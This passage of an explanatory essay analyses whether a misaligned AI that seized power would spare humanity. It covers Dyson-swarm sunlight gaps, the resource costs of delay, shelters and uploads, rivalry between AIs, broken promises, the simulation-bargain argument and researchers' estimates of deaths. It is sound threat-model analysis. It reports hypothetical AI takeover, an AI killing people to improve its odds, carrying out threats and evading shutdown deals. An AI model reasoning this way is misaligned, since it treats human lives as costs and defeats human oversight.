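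The gap also has to follow Earth around the Sun. A fixed gap would have to be a band covering Earth's whole yearly path. If the Sun were a point, the band would take up *R*/*d*, or 4.3 × 10^-5, of the sphere, where *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun. With the Sun's real size, the band would take up 0.7 percent of a sphere at Mercury's distance. If the Sun's output were Bernard Arnault's fortune, Earth's sunlight would be $77 of it and this band about $1.3 billion.

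Collectors in ordinary orbits can't leave such a band empty, because the plane of every orbit passes through the Sun. Each collector must cross the plane of Earth's orbit twice per orbit, unless it stays in that plane all the time. The AI could instead use collectors that hover on the pressure of sunlight, but these would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. Otherwise, collectors would have to turn edge-on to the Sun as they crossed.

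Collectors would lose much less sunlight if they turned away from the Sun only when Earth was lined up behind them. A collector at Mercury's distance would pass through the moving gap in about five or six hours, then turn back to face the Sun.

The AI could also close the gap and light Earth artificially. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* suggests that an AI "nice" enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources. Suppose the swarm turns a third of the sunlight it collects into electricity, and lamps or lasers turn half of that into light. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight would then take six times as much sunlight as Earth naturally receives.

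| Method | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| Artificial visible light for present cropland only | about 4 × 10^-11 |
| Natural sunlight, with every other ray caught | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Artificial replacement of all Earth's sunlight | about 3 × 10^-9 |
| Collectors at Mercury's distance that turn aside | 1.4 × 10^-5, or less if others catch the spill |
| Fixed band at Mercury's distance | 0.7 percent |

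Lighting only cropland would take less power than Earth naturally receives from the Sun, but forests and plankton would die in the dark. Even the most generous methods would use only a small share of the resources of an AI with a complete swarm. The methods differ more in upkeep, since a fixed gap in the swarm needs little maintenance once it exists, while lamps and turning collectors have to keep working for as long as people live on Earth.

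Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on how swarms of collectors fail. Without constant guidance, the collectors drift and begin to collide, and the debris could spread into a gap that the AI had meant to keep clear. An AI that spared Earth while building the swarm would therefore have to keep caring about Earth afterward.

### Partial swarms and the goals that need complete ones

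A small swarm of collectors would barely affect the light that reaches Earth. A swarm that blocked a millionth of the Sun's output would dim Earth by a millionth at most. At the efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it would deliver about 1.3 × 10^20 watts, some six million times what humanity uses. But once a swarm covered 1 percent of the Sun, it would take fewer than seven more doublings to cover the rest.

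The last part of the sunlight is the hardest to collect, because collectors on scattered orbits shade each other. If their total area is *N* times that of a sphere around the Sun at their distance, they block a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*N*) of the light. Armstrong and Sandberg's design has *N* equal to 1, so with random orbits it would block 63 percent and leave Earth with slightly less light than Mars gets now. Blocking 99 percent would take 4.6 times as much collecting area. Dyson considered civilisations that had too little accessible matter to use all their star's light. An indifferent AI might also stop early and leave Earth some light, though probably too little for present farming.

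Even very ambitious goals may not need a complete swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of its power could launch small self-copying probes towards all of the roughly 760 million galaxies reachable at 80 percent of the speed of light. A swarm that blocked only 0.1 percent of the Sun could do the same in 250 days. But launching probes that carried 500-tonne factories would take a complete swarm 11,400 years.

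A complete swarm makes the most sense for an agent that can always use more power, for example to run more computers. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky expects such an AI to enclose the whole Sun. But the last part of the light takes the most effort to collect and might not be worth it.

An agent that wanted as much computing as physics allows might prefer to take the Sun apart and store the material rather than let it shine. *On Eating the Sun* cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that a computer's maximum speed depends on its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. The Sun will turn only about 0.03 percent of its mass into light over the next five billion years. Lifting a kilogram off the Sun takes about 21,000 times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, and removing all of the Sun's material would use its entire output for tens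 of millions of years.

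## What sparing humanity would cost, and whether it would be paid

A powerful AI could carry out enormous plans without killing people, but sparing them would use some of its resources. If that amount is tiny compared with everything the AI could get, even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 3 leaves this possibility open, because its guarantee fails when the human region matters more to the agent than the extra resources do.

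### Soares and Christiano

Paul Christiano commented on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, which asks only what a completely indifferent AI would do. Christiano largely accepts Soares's answer. He writes that an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people, and he finds the side effects of rapid industry a more plausible cause than a swarm around the Sun. But he objects that Soares never says how much the AI would gain. Christiano guesses that killing people would add between a trillionth and a billionth to its resources. Even a very weak preference for or against human survival would then matter more to its decision than the resources.

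He points out that people would happily spend a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they don't believe in. He could understand someone giving a 50 percent chance that an AI would care a little about people, but not a 10 percent chance.

Soares replied that he hadn't thought about this much but considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build its own improved version instead of keeping the people who already exist. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals don't suffer. He does not claim to be confident that nobody would survive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and he cares mainly about who gets the rest of the universe.

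Shulman, who had suggested building AIs with modest demands, agreed with Christiano almost entirely. He wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should have good evidence for that particular claim. Soares had argued that dismantling people would be easier for an AI than stopping them from building a rival. Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using much more energy than the person's body does. A trillionth of the Sun's output would supply 48 kilowatts per person, enough for food, air and dozens of today's most powerful AI processors.

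Soares's and Christiano's main arguments are compatible, since Soares describes what indifference would lead to and Christiano asks how likely indifference is. But they disagree about how hard it is to make an AI care slightly about humans. Soares thinks that making it care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as getting it to share human goals in full. Christiano thinks such concern could easily arise without anyone intending it.

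### How a delay becomes a cost

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects this delay to be the main disadvantage for the AI. The universe's expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later can reach fewer of them.

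*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the distance a civilisation can ever travel as a budget. A traveller moving at speed *v* from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂ covers a distance of

*R* = ∫ *v* / *a*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe relative to today, and *R* is distance measured at the universe's present scale. As *a* grows, each light-year travelled adds less to *R*. A traveller who left today at the speed of light and never stopped would cover *R*ₘₐₓ, about 16.6 billion light-years. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region within that distance the affectable universe.

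Waiting Δ years before leaving shortens the radius of the reachable region by Δ light-years. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost is about 3Δ/*R*ₘₐₓ. For one year this is 1.8 × 10^-10, or one part in 5.5 billion, which agrees with the "one part in five billion" in Ord's *The precipice* (2020). A one-month delay loses 1.5 × 10^-11. Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would forfeit well under a billionth of long-run resources is therefore right for any delay much shorter than five and a half years.

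The length of the delay depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose an AI could let its industry on Earth grow until the waste heat equalled 10 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, which would be disastrous for people. If it stopped at 1 percent instead and continued growing in space, it would fall behind by at most 3.3 doublings.

| Industry doubles every | Greatest delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
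|---|---|---|
| Month | 3.3 months | 5 × 10^-11 |
| Year | 3.3 years | 6 × 10^-10 |
| Five years | 17 years | 3 × 10^-9 |

Greenblatt's estimate of less than a month assumes very fast industry, but even a slow one would lose only a few billionths.

The resources people kept using would hardly matter to such an AI. The 760 million galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg count as reachable contain roughly 8 × 10^19 stars, if each galaxy has 100 billion. The AI would lose about a billionth as much by giving humanity the whole Solar System forever as it would from a month's delay. Sparing humanity would be a greater sacrifice for an AI with no interest in other stars, because the Earth's sunlight, rock and metal would be a much larger share of everything it could use.

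A month's delay would lose the AI only a tiny share of the universe, but that share is roughly a billion stars. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, and the reader thinks this is enough to make it slow its expansion. But the AI would lose 8 million stars in a delay of only a few hours. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at a seventh of a star.

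Christiano's comparison with human spending fits an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources, as some people do for charity, or one that values each extra star less than the last. But an AI that put a small fixed value on each life and always wanted more stars could care about people and still decide that a month was too long to wait to spare them.

### The Earth, shelters or stored minds

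An AI with only a slight motive to spare humanity might also choose a way that uses few resources. Greenblatt ranks preserving the Earth as the option that would take the most resources, followed by keeping people physically alive, and then by keeping them only as uploads, which are scanned minds running on computers. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take under a billionth of the AI's resources, and that uploads would take perhaps a trillionth, which corresponds to a delay of two days. The table compares the power each option would need, assuming that people in shelters live on food and oxygen made with electricity and that an uploaded mind uses 20 watts, as a brain does.

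| What the AI keeps | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth in natural sunlight | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| 8 billion people in sealed shelters | 1.1 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^-14 |
| 8 billion uploaded minds | 1.6 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^-16 |
| Stored records of minds that nobody runs | Almost none | Almost none |

An AI could therefore boil the oceans and still keep everyone alive somewhere. Some of the disagreement about whether an AI would kill everyone is about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would still object after thinking it over. Soares goes further and says that every plausible future he can see for humanity after a takeover involves something he would call death.

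Early on, when the AI's industry used only as much power as humanity does today, feeding everyone in shelters and supplying them with oxygen would take more than half of that power. By the time industry was 600 times larger and its heat had become deadly, the same supplies would take about a thousandth. If industry doubled every year, using that much power for shelters would delay its growth by about half a day, not counting the work of building them. An AI that meant to save people this way would have to plan for it before the Earth became unlivable.

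A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that an AI could care a little about people but not enough to keep them alive. People now get air and a mild climate for free. If an AI were taking the Earth apart, both would have to be manufactured, and an AI willing to pay only a dollar for someone's survival would not pay for a place in a space habitat. The commenter adds that an AI might prefer a world with one more happy person in it, other things being equal, and still prefer to use that person's matter for something else.

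### When a slight motive would fail

Greenblatt's figure of a billionth applies only to an extremely patient AI. He thinks a slight motive to spare humanity could fail if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it wanted. An AI with a discount rate of just over 0.001 percent a year would lose a millionth from that delay. At 1 percent a year, it would lose about one part in 1,200, some 50 million times as much as an AI that doesn't discount at all. Governments commonly use rates of several percent when they evaluate projects. But impatience would also make an AI less interested in a long takeover, so the AIs that seized power might be more patient than most.

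Competition between AIs could make sparing humanity an even greater sacrifice. Suppose two equally large AIs double their industries every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, about 20 billion times the share that a lone AI would lose by waiting as long. Christiano considers conflict of this kind the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

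If both AIs paused together, neither would fall behind, so rivals that cared slightly about people could gain from agreeing to spare the Earth, provided each could check that the other was keeping the agreement. Soares expects few long contests because he thinks one AI could quickly get far enough ahead to win. Commenters on his essay doubted that cooperation between AIs would help people much. One pointed out that AIs could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another noted that the colonial powers fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples.

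An AI that had not yet taken control would also have reasons to kill people that a slight motive to spare them could not outweigh. If it valued everyone's survival at a billionth of the resources it hoped to control, it would kill everyone to raise its chance of success by two billionths. Greenblatt accepts that only a strong motive to spare people would prevent many of these deaths. Christiano thinks the deaths are most likely if the AI is weak, because it might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way to protect itself from people except by killing them.

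An AI could also neglect a slight motive to spare humanity in favour of stronger ones. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing something that takes few resources, matters very little to them and is unrelated to their other work. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If Bernard Arnault gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

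An AI built on Earth would deal with people from the start, so humanity would be harder for it to overlook than a random cause. Taking people into account might complicate many of its plans, but a rule to keep its factories away from the Earth would be fairly simple to follow. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that an AI would know it had a motive to spare humanity and still neglect to act on it.

The calculation also assumes that the AI doesn't care where its resources come from. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth specifically into a giant data centre, and one that doesn't like humans very much. Suppose a company trained an AI to expand one industrial region, and the AI came to value that region for its own sake. No amount of resources from asteroids would make up for leaving the region alone, and the people who lived there would be in the AI's way.

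### Where a motive might come from

Greenblatt guesses that there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The reader who gave the example of the stars would put the chance no higher than 10 to 15 percent.

Training is the most direct way an AI might come to care about humans. Christiano argues that humans, the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, do care a little about weaker creatures. He thinks they would together spend well over a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. Evolution produced this concern incidentally. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so he sees no reason to be sure that AIs will care a million times less than humans do. A mind with many unrelated preferences is also more likely to have a kind one.

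Human kindness doesn't stop people from killing hundreds of millions of cattle a year. Christiano argues that people kill cows when it really helps them, but would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. If AIs were like this, people would be safe from an AI that stood to gain only a trillionth more resources by killing them, but not from one in a close race with rivals.

Soares doubts that an AI would be kind in any sense people would recognise. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human niceness depends on many details that could have turned out differently. Those details would differ in a very dissimilar mind, so its version of niceness could be unrecognisable. Christiano replies that most people would try something else if they found that a weaker species hated their help. After their exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and alter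 them to suit itself. Some readers found this more frightening than indifference, because an AI that cared about people in the wrong way could give them lives worse than death.

The reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that training would give an AI a motive to spare people at about 1 percent, arguing that developers who could make an AI care about people in a lasting way would probably have prevented the takeover too. This argument is less convincing if the AI cares only slightly. Such an AI could want nearly all of the universe for other purposes, seize it, and still prefer that people live.

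People might also try to bargain for their safety while they still had some power, for example by agreeing not to shut an AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares reject such deals in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not expect an AI to have anything like a human sense of honour, and nobody could punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word. The promise they discuss is for "a substantial fraction of the universe", which is vastly more than people would need. Keeping a promise to spare the Earth would mean giving up much less, but the AI would still need some reason to do so.

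An AI that expected to meet aliens might have a motive to keep people, or records of their minds, in case the aliens would pay for them. Greenblatt thinks it would be enough for a tiny fraction of alien civilisations to care. His more sceptical reader puts the chance of a motive from dealings with aliens at 5 to 10 percent, because the aliens would have to want humans in particular. Aliens who were kind in general might prefer to pay for a trillion happy beings of some other sort. If the AI sold only records, everyone on Earth could have died long before the sale.

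An AI could also spare people to protect its reputation. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* suggests that other superintelligences would hesitate to make agreements with an AI that had killed its creators. Another replies that these superintelligences would see humans as much like rocks, which cannot negotiate, so killing them would not count as betrayal. In a further comment, an imagined AI asks why humans should get a planet when every earlier generation of AI has as good a claim. One response is that people would only be asking to keep what they already have.

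### The bet on being in a simulation

A stranger argument relies on an AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, supposes that some civilisations like ours build a superintelligence that shares their goals. They could then use a little of their wealth to run many convincing simulations of societies that are about to build AI. When a misaligned AI took over one of these simulated worlds, they would watch whether it permanently bound itself to leave people alone on Earth. They would give it ten real planets if it did, and at most a server to run on if it didn't.

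An AI that had just seized power in the real world could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and suppose that sparing people in the real world costs one planet. The expected gain from sparing them, in planets, is

10*p* − (1 − *p*)

This is positive if *p* is greater than 1/11, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would spare people if it thought there was a 10 percent chance that it was in such a simulation.

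If sparing people also meant a month's delay, a real AI would give up about a billion stars rather than one planet, and the simulators would have to offer correspondingly more. For the bet to be attractive, they would have to offer more in total than all the misaligned AIs in the real world gave up. Each successful civilisation would need to set aside about 1.5 × 10^-11 of its resources for every civilisation that failed. If one in a thousand succeeded, each would still need to set aside only about 1.5 parts in 100 million.

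Soares objects that success might be far rarer, because the outcome for humanity may already be nearly settled and only a very unlikely run of luck could change it. If success required 75 coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads, failures would outnumber successes by 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, to one. That is more than the number of reachable stars, so a successful civilisation could not give up even one star per failure. Matolcsi does not believe the odds are that bad. He also argues that successes and failures could be counted from 200 years ago, when much less had been decided.

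Soares also thinks that successful civilisations might find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi answers that the plan needs only a few people willing to spend resources on it, and that he would be one of them. A more practical weakness is that the AI has to commit before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that put off the decision, or found the argument unpersuasive, would not spare anyone because of it. Matolcsi himself says the plan is not a sure defence.

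### Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates

Greenblatt has estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. His estimates are personal judgments that nobody can test, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort". He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
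|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | No figure, but about 50% of people die on average | 25% |

To estimate the deaths from industrial expansion, Greenblatt multiplies an 85 percent chance that an AI has a small motive to spare humans by an 80 percent chance that a small motive is enough, which gives about a 70 percent chance of survival. He then raises this slightly, because an AI might have a much stronger motive or might not want rapid growth. Using his reader's 10 to 15 percent instead of 85 would lower the 70 percent to about 10. His result therefore depends mostly on the chance of a small motive, the number with the least evidence behind it.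 In earlier comments on Soares's essay, he put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then at about a third, and in a later edit at 20 percent.

The writer John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects about 89 percent of people to die if an AI takes over. His main reason is that people would resist desperately if they saw that an AI was about to boil the oceans, and would either defeat it or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect, the AI would have to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to keep them alive afterwards. Levin thinks few AIs would fall in that range. He also expects a misaligned AI to be less rational than Greenblatt's calculation requires, because today's models often misbehave by slipping into a deluded or malicious character. Such an AI might kill everyone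 even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

Human resistance is a good reason to expect mass killing by an AI that people could still threaten. It is a weaker reason after a takeover as Greenblatt defines it, because AIs would then already hold effectively all power. An AI that had the resources for Shulman's guards could stop a rebellion without killing the rebels.

Levin supports his all-or-nothing prediction by comparison with plane crashes, which often kill everyone on board if they kill anyone, and seldom kill about half. But passengers all go through the same crash, whereas people live in very different places and conditions. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population, and waste heat could likewise make the tropics deadly while people nearer the poles survived. Levin's comparison with hospitals and armies, which can limit harm until they are overwhelmed,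 is more persuasive. People who escaped the worst heat would still need fertiliser, medicine and electricity, and many more would die if an AI had taken over the factories and power stations that supply these.
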